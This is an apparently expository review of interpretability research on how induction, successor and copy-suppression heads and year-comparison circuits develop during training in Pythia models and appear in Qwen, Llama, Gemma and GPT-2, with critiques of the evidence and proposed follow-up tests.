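Tigges and colleagues measure training progress in tokens, while other studies of the same models use training steps. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, 2 billion tokens corresponds to step 954 and 5 billion to step 2,384. The public checkpoints nearest to these steps are listed below.

| Checkpoint (step) | Tokens seen | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.4% |
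| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 2.1% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% |

In most of the models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, which agrees with earlier work that found them forming at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of all sizes. Greater-than behaviour appeared immediately afterwards, and successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, formed around the same time.

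These changes happen quickly relative to the spacing of the checkpoints, and there is no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. Suppose induction heads are first visible at step 1,000 and good year completions at step 2,000. The heads formed between steps 512 and 1,000 and the behaviour between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the gap between them could be anything from almost nothing to 1,488 steps, or 3.1 billion tokens. If two changes first appear at the same checkpoint, their order is unknown.

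*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* dates capabilities by a fixed rule. A capability emerges when the right answer becomes the model's top prediction, and its date is the midpoint between the first checkpoint where this holds and the checkpoint before it. A capability first seen at step 1,000 is therefore dated to step 756, give or take 244 steps, and one first seen at step 2,000 is dated to step 1,500, give or take 500. The rule makes dates comparable between runs, but it can't show which of two capabilities emerged first if both emerged between the same two checkpoints.

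The figure of 2 billion tokens also depends on how the developers trained Pythia. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compares models trained with different batch sizes (how much text each step covers) and context sizes (how long each passage is). With a larger batch or context, induction heads form after fewer steps but more tokens. A model from another family may well form them at a different point by either count, even if the mechanism is the same.

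### Successor scores fall while performance holds

In the later version of their paper, Tigges and colleagues report that the summed succession score of the heads in the year circuit eventually declined later in training, even though performance on the year task did not.

One head taking over from another can't explain the decline by itself, because the total falls only if the heads losing the function lose more than the others gain. Such a handover does occur between two successor heads in Pythia-160M, late in training.

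Tigges and colleagues suggest that there may be fewer successor heads late in training, each with a larger effect on the logits. The succession score does not measure the size of a head's effect, so the total score can fall while the combined effect stays the same. For example, suppose that at step 10,000 four heads each score 0.7 and add 0.5 to the logit of the next year. If only two of them still score 0.7 at step 100,000, but each now adds 1.0, the total score falls from 2.8 to 1.4 while the combined effect on the logit remains 2.0.

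They offer this as a possibility and do not report the heads' effect on the logits over time. Ablating the successor heads at both checkpoints would test it. If the suggestion is right, the year score should drop about as much at the late checkpoint as at the early one.

Other changes could produce the same curves. The succession test isn't limited to numbers, so a head that stops raising Tuesday after Monday gets a lower score even if it still raises 33 after 32. The test also gives each head a simplified input, the word's representation after the first MLP. A head in the last layer of Pythia-160M normally reads a residual stream that eleven earlier layers have added to. If training changes what those layers add, the head may adapt and still work on real text while failing on the simplified input. Or the heads may have become less important because other components have taken over part of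 their function. The year score can stay level in all of these cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### Appearing together is weak evidence of cause

Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that the heads they tracked produce the new abilities, because these heads contribute most to performance in each task's circuit and form at the same time as the ability or just before it. They add that a limit on how fast these heads can form may explain why larger models don't learn faster.

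For the year task, this argument is weaker than it sounds. In GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues found that the MLPs make the comparison and the attention heads mainly supply the start year. Tigges and colleagues confirmed that successor and induction heads appear in the Pythia models' year circuits, but they did not track what the MLPs do across checkpoints. The curves for the heads would look the same even if the MLPs learned to compare numbers around step 1,500.

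The timing is not very specific either. Tigges and colleagues report that abilities on all four of their tasks tend to develop at the same number of tokens. Two of those tasks, pronouns and verb agreement, depend mostly on MLPs. Many parts of the model change quickly in this period, and any of them would appear to emerge together with the year behaviour.

A successor head also does less than the task seems to require. After 1732, a pure successor head raises the probability of 33, while all 67 endings from 33 to 99 are correct. The usual score, probability difference, does not capture this gap. If one model puts 80% of its probability on 33 and another puts 4% on each of the twenty endings from 33 to 52, with nothing on any other two-digit ending, both score 0.80, although the first has only learned to count up by one.

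Hanna and colleagues used a second measure that separates these two models. They call it cutoff sharpness:

cutoff sharpness = P(start year + 1) − P(start year − 1)

The counting model has a cutoff sharpness of 80% and the spread-out model 4%. GPT-2 Small has a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%, so it is much closer to the spread-out model. The published learning curves for Pythia include only the probability difference, so they show when a model starts to favour later years, which could be before it treats all later years as possible answers.

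Real successor heads do not match the definition exactly, however, and their behavior is somewhat closer to the year task than the definition suggests. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) identifies L9H1 as the strongest successor head in GPT-2 Small. Its successor score on the numerals from 1 to 97 is 87.37%, compared with an average of 3.29% for all heads, and it often outputs the next number or a higher one. L9H1 is also in Hanna and colleagues' year circuit, where it is the only attention head among the most important direct contributors to the logits. Its copy score is 59%, which fits Hanna and colleagues' observation that the heads in the circuit pass on the start year itself.

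*Successor Heads* (2023), which found successor heads in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, also reports a "greater-than bias". A language model was much more likely to answer with numbers above those in the prompt than with numbers below them, and an analysis of the weights also showed the bias. So successor heads may do a small part of the comparison on their own. But this evidence comes from fully trained models, and it doesn't show that the year score rises because these heads form.

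When the prompt contains 17, then 32, then 17 again, an induction head raises the probability of 32. The score counts 32 as wrong, so an induction head can help only if a later component uses the copied 32 to raise the probability of higher numbers, as the MLPs do in GPT-2 Small. A model that has learned to copy the start year but not yet to compare other years with it should do worse than one that ignores the start year.

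### The start year first hurts and then helps

At two points in training, Dahiya and Blondin tested how the start year affects the model's answer. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in the start year. While running one prompt, they replaced the residual stream at the start year's last two digits, across an early band of layers, with the residual stream from the other prompt, and let the rest of the model run as usual. If the model uses the start year well, this replacement should lower its score.

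At the end of training, the replacement lowers the score by a large amount. At step 1,000, the same replacement improves the score in all three models. The table gives the change in the probability difference, with uncertainty intervals in brackets. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which later years get more total probability than the remaining endings, and chance is 50%.

| Model | Accuracy at step 1,000 | Effect of replacement at step 1,000 | Effect of replacement at the end |
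|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32.0% | +0.082 (0.017 to 0.148) | −0.737 (−0.824 to −0.651) |
| Pythia-410M | 55.3% | +0.097 (0.036 to 0.158) | −0.667 (−0.747 to −0.588) |
| Pythia-1B | 26.7% | +0.319 (0.285 to 0.356) | −0.732 (−0.819 to −0.648) |

At step 1,000, the models already use the start year, and on average it pushes them towards wrong answers. Replacing the start year changes the score, which would not happen if the models ignored it. Low accuracy alone would not show this, because a model that ignored the start year and always favoured low endings could also fall below 50%. Step 1,000 comes after 2.1 billion tokens, about when Tigges and colleagues first see induction heads and just before they see the year behaviour.

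Simple copying would produce this result. Suppose an early model puts 30% of its probability on whatever two digits it reads at the start year. For a war that began in 1732, it puts the 30% on 32, which is wrong and contributes −0.30 to the score. Replacing the signal at the start year with the one from 1760 moves the 30% to 60, which counts as right and contributes +0.30. Replacing it with the one from 1715 moves the 30% to 15, which is still wrong and contributes −0.30. If the replacement years are later as often as they are earlier, the average contribution rises from −0.30 to zero, although the model has only copied a different number.

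Now suppose the finished model puts 90% of its probability on the twenty years after the number it reads. The signal from 1760 makes it favour 61 to 80, which are still right for a war that began in 1732, but the signal from 1710 makes it favour 11 to 30, which are all wrong. The average score drops from 0.90 to about zero. In this example, the vector at the start year could carry the same information at both checkpoints, the year's last two digits. The sign changes because later layers have learned to use that information differently.

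The experiment doesn't establish that this happens in Pythia. On the IOI task, where the same models also perform below chance for part of training, Dahiya and Blondin traced the wrong answers to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. They did not do the same for the year comparison, and they do not claim that the two tasks share a mechanism. Replacing the whole residual stream at one position shows that something there affects the answer, but not which feature matters, which heads carry it to the end of the sentence, or which MLPs act on it.

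For the year task, Dahiya and Blondin describe only the replacement from another year, so the improvement at step 1,000 could come from removing the original year, adding a different one, or both. On IOI, they also used random vectors of the same length and got nearly the same effects, which showed that disrupting the original signal was enough.

At step 1,000, Pythia-410M already has an accuracy of 55.3%, yet replacing the start year still helps, so the start year can do harm without bringing the model below chance. This could happen if copying lowers the score on most prompts while something else, such as a general bias toward high endings, keeps it just above zero on slightly more than half of them. The larger effect in Pythia-1B is also hard to interpret, because the bigger model may have learned to predict two digits earlier in training.

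Dahiya and Blondin ran a similar test on subject-verb agreement and found no reversal. The effect was +0.020 at step 256 and +0.022 at the end of training, so the sign does not flip on every task. The comparison is weak, though, because the agreement test replaced the signal at a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, which a model should ignore at every stage, whereas the year task can't be solved without the start year.

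The circuit of a finished model is a poor guide to how the model works at step 1,000. The start year feeds the answer at both checkpoints, but its effect at step 1,000 has the opposite sign from its effect in the finished model. A researcher who looked only for the connection might wrongly conclude that the mechanism was already in place at step 1,000 and only needed to grow stronger.

The reported results cover only step 1,000 and the end of training, so they don't show exactly when the reversal happens. The rise in Tigges and colleagues' curves just after 2 billion tokens suggests that it happens within the few thousand steps after step 1,000. Applying the logit lens to the MLPs at those checkpoints would be a direct way to look for it. In GPT-2 Small, MLPs 9 and 10 raise only later years. If the copying account is right, this pattern should be weak or missing in Pythia at step 1,000, while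 some attention heads already raise the start year, and the pattern should appear as the score begins to climb.

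## The year comparison in larger models and other families

At the end of training, all the Pythia models except Pythia-70M score about the same on the year task. This is weak evidence that they compare years in the same way. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for small models to learn, so a larger model has little room to score higher, whatever mechanism it uses.

### Larger models have larger circuits

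The circuits tend to have more nodes in larger models. Tigges and colleagues counted the nodes (attention heads and MLPs) in the circuits of five Pythia models, averaged each model's counts over all its checkpoints, and compared the averages with model size. The correlation was 0.9 on the greater-than task, 0.72 on both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 on gendered pronouns.

A correlation of 0.9 means that the five points lie close to a rising straight line, but the line may not be steep. Averages that rise from 50 nodes to 55 could correlate with model size as strongly as averages that rise from 50 to 500. With only five points, the 95% interval around 0.9 runs from 0.09 to 0.99 by the usual approximation. The averages also cover all of training, not just the finished models, and Tigges and colleagues found that circuit sizes sometimes fluctuated a lot between checkpoints, with no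 clear pattern by model or task.

They interpret the increase as more heads doing the same job, rather than more specialised heads. On the year task, this might mean that twenty heads in Pythia-2.8B copy the start year to the final position, compared with seven in GPT-2 Small. But they illustrate the idea with IOI and do not report how many heads perform each role. They also say that an appendix briefly analyses the year circuit, but it covers only the IOI circuit.

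The rule that a circuit must keep 80% of the model's score could produce the same increase without any spreading of roles. Suppose, for simplicity, that contributions add up, and that ten components supply 75% of the score in both a small model and a large one. In the small model, 40 other components supply the remaining 25%, at 0.625% each. The circuit needs eight of them to reach 80%, so it has 18 components. In the large model, 1,000 other components supply the remaining 25%, at 0.025% each. The circuit needs 200 of them, so it has 210 components, although the main part of the mechanism is still ten components.

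Errors in ranking the connections would add to this effect. Pythia-160M has 11,467 connections, and Pythia-2.8B has 542,257. If the gradient method wrongly placed one connection in a thousand near the top of the ranking, about 11 connections would be misplaced in Pythia-160M and 542 in Pythia-2.8B. Each could bring new components into the circuit.

Pythia-70M has only 54 heads and MLPs, so its circuit can't have more than 54 nodes. A larger model's circuit can have more nodes but make up a smaller share of the model. For example, a circuit of 40 nodes would cover 74% of Pythia-70M, while a circuit of 200 would cover 19% of Pythia-2.8B.

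A more informative count would include only heads that copy the start year and whose removal lowers the score by at least some threshold, such as 1%. In the invented example, if the ten main components were all such heads and contributed equally, the count would be ten in both models. If Tigges and colleagues are right about roles spreading, this count should rise with model size. Comparing Pythia-410M with Pythia-1.4B would also help, because they have the same number of layers and heads. If their circuits are about the same size, circuit size probably grows with the number of available components rather than the number of parameters.

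### Number comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Pythia models share a design and training data, so similarities between them may not extend to other families. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for a number-comparison circuit in six models from Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. Their paper, *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, came from a student research workshop.

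Their prompts had the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and they counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right one of "Yes" and "No" the higher logit. They kept only models that answered at least 98% of 1,000 random prompts correctly. For each experiment they paired a prompt whose answer is "Yes" with a copy in which the two numbers had changed places, so that the answer became "No". They then ran the "No" prompt while replacing one component's output with its output on the "Yes" prompt, and measured how much of the gap this closed:

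effect = (patched score − "No" prompt score) ÷ ("Yes" prompt score − "No" prompt score)

The score is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". If it is −4 on one prompt and 4 on the other, and the replacement raises it from −4 to −1, the effect is 3/8, or 0.375. The strongest head in Qwen2.5-3B has an effect of about this size. The table gives the effects of the three strongest heads in each model on four-digit numbers.

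| Model | Accuracy | Strongest head | Its effect | Second head's effect | Third head's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | L17H1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | L24H5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | L22H5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | L18H15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 98.1% | L15H4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma2-9B-instruct | 99.8% | L25H8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

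The most detailed results come from Qwen2.5-3B. Two heads, L24H5 and L24H7, have the largest effects whether the numbers have two, four or eight digits. Bhardia and colleagues plotted the heads' outputs using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The outputs for "Yes" and "No" prompts formed clearly separate groups. The same separation appeared in the residual stream entering layer 25 but not in the one entering layer 24. Adding the main direction of variation to a head's output, or subtracting it, shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" roughly in proportion to the size of the change, and often reversed the answer.

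Bhardia and colleagues also found that L20H12 feeds both L24H5 and L24H7, with effects of 0.15 and 0.10 on the respective connections. L24H5 is the largest contributor to a neuron in MLP 30 that promotes "Yes", and L24H7 is the largest contributor to a neuron in MLP 31 that promotes "No". They interpret this as a circuit that splits into two branches, one for each answer.

They report the same structure in all the Qwen models, and "Yes" and "No" prompts do separate at the strongest head's layer in each. The evidence for the two branches is thinner. Their lists of important neurons cover only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-4B, where a single head stands out, the strongest connection they list has an effect of just 0.019 and starts from L22H6 rather than the strongest head, L22H5.

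In Llama and Gemma, the two kinds of prompt are already separate before the strongest head. They separate by layer 13 in Llama, whose strongest head is in layer 15. In Gemma, whose strongest head is in layer 25, the separation begins around layer 18 and then grows. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these heads pass on and amplify a signal from earlier components, and that many components share the computation. They did not trace connections or neurons in these two models because they had found no small set of heads to start from.

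The case for a difference from the Qwen models is stronger for Gemma than for Llama. Gemma's top three heads have almost equal effects, as one would expect if many heads shared the computation. Llama's strongest head has about 2.6 times the effect of the next one, compared with 1.7 times in Qwen2.5-7B. By this measure, the computation is at least as concentrated in Llama as in Qwen2.5-7B, so the contrast between Llama and the Qwen models rests mainly on how early the separation appears.

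The plots of the residual stream are not decisive evidence about when the model makes the comparison either, because they show only the two directions with the most variation, and "Yes" and "No" prompts could differ along another. For example, if the comparison accounted for 2% of the variation entering layer 24 in Qwen2.5-3B, and the identity of the digits accounted for most of the rest, the plot would miss a comparison that an earlier layer had already made. A classifier trained on the whole vector at each layer would be a better test of when the information appears.

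Size, extra training or family could each explain the contrast, because Llama and Gemma are the two largest models in the study and the only two that Bhardia and colleagues label "instruct", meaning that developers trained them further to follow instructions. A four-digit number also appears to take up four tokens in Qwen and Gemma but only two in Llama, judging by the positions that Bhardia and colleagues report. Llama therefore receives several digits in one token, which might allow it to compare numbers in an earlier layer.

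Chance differences between training runs could also be the cause, since each model comes from one run. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examined this for heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters trained from different random seeds. Within each size, the heads developed in very similar ways across seeds, and the timing was highly correlated between sizes. This makes chance a less likely explanation for large differences, but attending to the previous token is much simpler than comparing two numbers.

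### How the yes-or-no question differs from the year task

Bhardia and colleagues chose their prompts to avoid the induction-like behaviour that a year range can trigger. This makes their study a poor direct test of whether the mechanism in GPT-2 Small exists in larger models. In "Is 1923 > 1987?", the prompt contains both numbers, and the model has to use them to choose between two answers. The year task supplies only one number, and the model has to raise the probability of a range of possible endings.

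The difference in tasks could explain the difference in circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the MLPs make the comparison, whereas in Qwen2.5-3B the output of two attention heads already distinguishes "Yes" from "No". Qwen may compare numbers differently, or a yes-or-no question may only require the result in a different form. Testing the same model on both tasks could distinguish these possibilities.

The year task has to be adapted for a model that reads numbers one digit at a time. After "1732 to the year 17", the model predicts the tens digit first. Any digit from 4 to 9 guarantees a later year and any digit from 0 to 2 is wrong, but 3 could lead to 31, which is wrong, or 38, which is right. To calculate the usual score, researchers would have to multiply the probabilities of the two digits for each ending. The mechanism might also have to change, because the model would choose the ending in two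 steps.

### Features instead of heads

No published study seems to trace which MLPs or neurons compare years in a Pythia model. The detailed accounts of this comparison come from GPT-2. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) shows that this kind of tracing is possible in larger models. It traces addition in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and finds that MLPs 14 to 18 mainly read the two numbers and build a representation of their sum, while MLPs 19 to 27 mainly use that representation to produce the answer.

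Some researchers divide an MLP's work into learned features instead of neurons. They train a second network to describe the model's internal activity with a large set of these features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) used one such method to recover a greater-than circuit in GPT-2, and compared it with the one Hanna and colleagues found by hand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* goes further and describes what individual features contribute to the year comparison.

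Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small. The transcoder reads the input to each MLP and learns to predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. It has 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in total. The researchers ran the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and took the 16 features that contributed most to each of the ten most likely endings. They then varied the start year over about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered every two-digit ending. This produced a grid for each feature, with start years on one axis and endings on the other.

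None of the features that Goodfire highlights makes the whole comparison by itself. A feature that did would have a diagonal boundary in its grid, with the cut-off rising with the start year, and none of these has one. The layer 8 feature that most strongly promotes 18 promotes endings above 12, especially above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature promotes endings above about 15, also largely regardless of the start year, and on ordinary text it is active before large prices and percentages as well as dates.

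Other features respond to only a few start years. One is active for start years ending in 06 to 14, and it raises endings from about 10 to 30 and lowers those above. Another affects the answer only when the start year ends in 11. One influential feature works against the task by raising low endings after low start years. Some features follow number patterns. One raises even endings after odd start years, another raises multiples of five, and a third tends to raise endings with last digit 2 after start years with last digit 1.

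These results suggest that GPT-2 Small combines a general preference for large numbers with many narrower rules. If the start year is 1790, for instance, other features would have to cancel the one that raises 62. This fits Hanna and colleagues' finding that no single neuron produces the cut-off that moves with the start year. However, Goodfire's features look less orderly than the neurons, and some resemble entries in a lookup table.

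The method may exaggerate the disorder. Goodfire selected all the features from a single prompt, which favored features useful for 1711 over features that work for every year, and the researchers chose the published examples by hand. The grids also disagree with other evidence, since the feature that affects the answer only after 11 is active in many other contexts in ordinary text. Goodfire suggests that the grids may mislead because they consider each feature alone, and that selecting features over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The transcoder is also imperfect, with a reported token accuracy of 59%.

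Following features could still add a lot to a comparison across model sizes. Researchers can't match heads between Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, but they could match features by their grids, whatever layer they are in. If the larger model had many more features with nearly identical grids, that would support the idea that more components share each role. If it had features for narrower ranges of start years, the roles themselves would have changed. Comparing features would also show whether larger models rely less on special cases and more on a general rule, which counting heads and MLPs can't show. Tigges and colleagues hoped that others would check their findings on circuits built from learned features.

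Such a comparison would need to control for differences between the transcoders. A transcoder with twice as many features might split a feature that covers start years 06 to 14 into two narrower ones, and the model would seem to have more special cases even though it hadn't changed. Training several transcoders of different sizes on the same Pythia model would show how much of the difference comes from the method. Transcoders also approximate only the MLPs, so researchers would still need to examine the attention heads that carry the start year to the MLPs.

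## When copy suppression appears during training

In the Pythia models, copy-suppression heads form at about the same time as the name-mover heads that copy the correct name on the IOI task. Tigges and colleagues saw name-movers appear after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads developed at different speeds and reached different strengths across models.

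This period runs from about step 950 to step 3,800, and only three public checkpoints fall within it (steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000). Three checkpoints are enough to place both kinds of head in the same early phase of training, but too few to establish which came first.

The evidence for differences in strength comes from the workshop version, because the rescaled curves in the later one hide them.

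### The scores for Pythia-160M

The workshop version's plot of copy-suppression scores for Pythia-160M has an axis that stops at about 0.006, so no head seems to reach the 10% that Tigges and colleagues require of a copy-suppression head. But their diagram of the IOI circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M includes two such heads: L8H9, which helps the model on IOI, and L9H5, which hurts it.

They don't explain the mismatch. The plot may use a different scale, in which case it could still show when the heads changed, but not whether they ever passed the threshold. Or they may have labelled the two heads mainly by their effect on IOI, in which case Pythia-160M may have no copy-suppression head in McDougall and colleagues' sense. Either way, these scores don't show when copy suppression appears in Pythia-160M, so the evidence for the claim about timing has to come from the other models. At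 least one of them presumably has a head well above the threshold, since the axis of the plot comparing models runs to 0.4.

### A period of wrong answers

Dahiya and Blondin started with the model's behaviour rather than its heads, measuring how often it gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one. A model that can't tell the two names apart scores 50%. Pythia-160M starts near 50%, falls to 31.7% at step 2,000, and later gets nearly every prompt right. Pythia-410M falls to 29.3% at the same step, and Pythia-1B falls to 36.3% at step 1,000. These low points come after 2.1 to 4.2 billion tokens, when, according to Tigges and colleagues, name-mover and copy-suppression heads are forming.

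The models were improving overall at the time. On a fixed sample of the Pile, Pythia-160M's loss, a measure of its prediction error, fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000. The loss alone would not have shown that the model was getting worse at IOI.

The 31.7% accuracy measures how often the model ranks the correct name above the repeated one, not how often it answers with either name. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M gives the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and its top prediction is some other word on 98.7% of prompts.

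The drop appears on other prompts too, but its depth varies. With new names and new sentence templates, Pythia-160M scores 34.2% at step 2,000. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied grammar, it scores 2.9%. With two-token names, it scores 7.5% at step 2,000 and is still at 26.7% at step 3,000, so the timing of the recovery also depends on the prompts.

To find where in the prompt the problem lies, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John", across layers 3 to 5, with that from a prompt with a different name there. At the low point, this raised Pythia-160M's average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20. At the end of training, it lowered the difference from 3.79 to −0.33. Replacing the residual stream with random vectors of the same length had almost the same effect at both checkpoints. The information at the second "John" therefore hurts performance early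 on and becomes essential later, much as the start year does on the greater-than task. The effects of random replacement at the first "John", at "Mary" and at the word after the first "John" did not change sign during training.

### The heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin then looked for attention heads that cause the wrong preference. They chose the heads using one set of prompts and measured their effect on another, because heads chosen for being harmful on the first set will tend to look harmful there partly by chance.

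In the first stage, they replaced the output of one head at a time. They kept a head if replacing it raised both the correct name's probability and that name's lead over the more likely of two other names, the repeated name and a third name that is not in the prompt. This left 21 of 144 heads in Pythia-160M, 17 of 384 in Pythia-410M and 22 of 128 in Pythia-1B. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts and did not change the list after that.

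For the main test, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each selected head's output with its average output at the final position over many prompts in which no name occurs twice. They used an average to keep the replacement neutral, because the output from a single other prompt might carry a name of its own that could improve the score. They inserted this fixed average on new prompts that shared no names or templates with those used to compute it. The table gives the effect of replacing all the selected heads together at each model's low point, with 95% intervals in brackets. It includes a Pythia-160M that they trained themselves and saved every 50 steps around the drop.

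| Model | Heads replaced | Change in logit difference | Change in lead over the stronger rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 21 | +0.804 (0.529 to 1.132) | +0.501 (0.209 to 0.846) |
| Pythia-160M, retrained | 12 | +0.180 (0.004 to 0.362) | +0.115 (−0.072 to 0.292) |
| Pythia-410M | 17 | +0.285 (0.179 to 0.388) | +0.226 (0.103 to 0.345) |
| Pythia-1B | 22 | +0.381 (0.165 to 0.640) | +0.139 (−0.064 to 0.404) |

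All four models choose better between the two names when the prompt-specific output of these heads is replaced. The evidence is strongest for the released Pythia-160M and weakest for the retrained one, whose interval barely excludes zero. On the main test prompts, the average logit difference at the low point is −0.75 in Pythia-160M and −0.70 in Pythia-410M. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but the replacement would cancel the whole deficit in Pythia-160M and only about two-fifths of it in Pythia-410M. Something besides these heads probably contributes to the wrong preference in Pythia-410M.

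A head can be harmful without copying anything, so Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the selected heads copy names. They took a prompt with "John" in both places and changed only what these heads read at the first "John", replacing it with the signal from a prompt that had the other name there. In Pythia-160M, the logit for "John" fell by 2.03 and the logit for the other name rose by 2.26. The logits moved in the same directions in the other models, by as little as 0.36 and 0.42 in Pythia-1B. The heads carry the identity of the name they read, so Dahiya and Blondin call them copying heads.

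They also compared the selected heads with 200 sets of other heads that attend to the names and write to the output in similar ways. In the released Pythia-160M, the selected set improved the logit difference by 1.09 on these prompts, and no other set improved it by more than 0.06. In the retrained model, the selected set improved it by 0.319 and the best alternative by 0.316, so the choice of heads is much less certain there.

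Ordinary copying may be enough to explain the preference for John, since a head can copy John from two places and Mary from only one. If the model gave a name an extra boost for occurring twice, two mentions would raise the name's logit by more than the sum of what each mention does alone. Dahiya and Blondin found that two mentions raised it by less than that sum in every model, with a shortfall of 1.05 in Pythia-160M, 0.80 in Pythia-410M and 0.34 in Pythia-1B.

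This also suggests how name-mover heads can form while IOI answers are getting worse. Two of the four name-movers that Tigges and colleagues list in the finished Pythia-160M, L8H2 and L10H7, are among the 21 copying heads. (This L10H7 is unrelated to the head with the same label in GPT-2 Small.) The name-mover test assumes that a head attends to the right name, so a head can pass before the rest of the model has learned to direct its attention to Mary. Until then, it may copy John as well. In the released Pythia-160M, the same set of copying heads does eventually help with IOI.

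### How the suppressing head develops

In the finished models, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average over similar prompts. For each model, they picked the head whose replacement reduced the logit difference most: L8H9 in Pythia-160M, L12H12 in Pythia-410M and L11H0 in Pythia-1B. All three heads attend from the final position to the second mention of the repeated name and lower its logit. Dahiya and Blondin then followed each head back through training. The table shows the results for L8H9.

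| Step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct contribution to John's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 | 0.934 | −6.220 |

L8H9 gives less than 1% of its attention to the repeated name at the checkpoint where the model is most often wrong, and 85% a thousand steps later. No public checkpoint exists between these two, so we can't tell whether the change was sudden or gradual, or whether it came before or after accuracy began to recover.

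The head's effect on the output grew more slowly than its attention. Its direct contribution was about a fifth of its final size at step 3,000 and about three-quarters at step 5,000, even though its attention had dropped between the two. Dividing the contribution by the attention gives −1.6 at step 3,000, −6.6 at step 5,000 and −6.7 at the end. By this rough calculation, L8H9 had mostly learned where to attend by step 3,000 and how strongly to lower the logits of the tokens it attended to by step 5,000, or 10.5 billion tokens. Changes in the matrix that converts vectors into logits could also explain part of the growth.

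In Pythia-410M, the two measurements move in opposite directions after step 3,000. L12H12's attention to the repeated name rises from 0.062 at the low point to 0.722 at step 3,000, then falls to 0.336 by the end of training. Over that later period, its direct contribution strengthens from −0.246 to −2.10. Judged by attention alone, the head would seem to lose about half its role, even though its effect grows more than eightfold. For Pythia-1B, Dahiya and Blondin measured only the low point and the end of training. Between them, L11H0's attention rises from 0.014 to 0.527 and its contribution strengthens from −0.025 to −7.27.

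Following one head back from the end of training can miss another head that lowered John's logit earlier but then stopped. A second experiment covers more heads but also selects them at the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin identified 15 suppressing heads in the finished version of their retrained Pythia-160M, then applied the same replacement to these heads and to the copying heads throughout training. The copying heads were already reliably harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint tested. Accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, and the suppressing heads first became reliably helpful at step 6,000.

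This is the clearest evidence that copying comes first. If accuracy in this run rose above 50% well before step 6,000, as it did within a few thousand steps in the released models, something other than these 15 heads probably began the recovery. One possibility is better steering of the name-movers.

### Moving the finished head into the early model

At the end of training, the suppressing heads have a large effect on the logit difference. Replacing L8H9's output with its average lowers the logit difference by 2.66 in Pythia-160M, and the equivalent replacements lower it by 1.76 in Pythia-410M and 1.59 in Pythia-1B. The models still prefer the correct name on 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts, respectively. These effects may be slightly overestimated, because Dahiya and Blondin chose the head with the largest effect in each model.

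To test whether the head's development could account for the recovery, they copied its finished weights into the same head at the low point. These weights determine what the head attends to and what it writes. Everything else in the early model stayed as it was, and the model ran normally, so the transplanted head had to work with the early model's own signals. The share of the gap that it closes is

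share closed = (score with transplant − score at low point) ÷ (final score − score at low point)

For Pythia-160M, this is (0.849 + 0.753) ÷ (3.790 + 0.753), or 35.3%.

| Model | Logit difference at low point | With transplanted head | At end of training | Share closed | Accuracy with transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
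| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

Transplanting a single head is enough to reverse the average preference in all three models. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads together closed only −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the gap, so the improvement does not come simply from using fully trained weights. The transplanted head calculates its attention from the early model's residual stream and still lowers John's logit enough to affect the preference, so that stream already contained the information the head needs to find John when the model was getting most prompts wrong.

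Other components account for the remaining gap. In Pythia-410M, adding the final trained weights of eight heads that promote the correct name increased the share of the gap closed from 67.9% to 88.1%. The fully trained model both promotes "Mary" and suppresses "John", and the suppressing head contributes only part of this effect.

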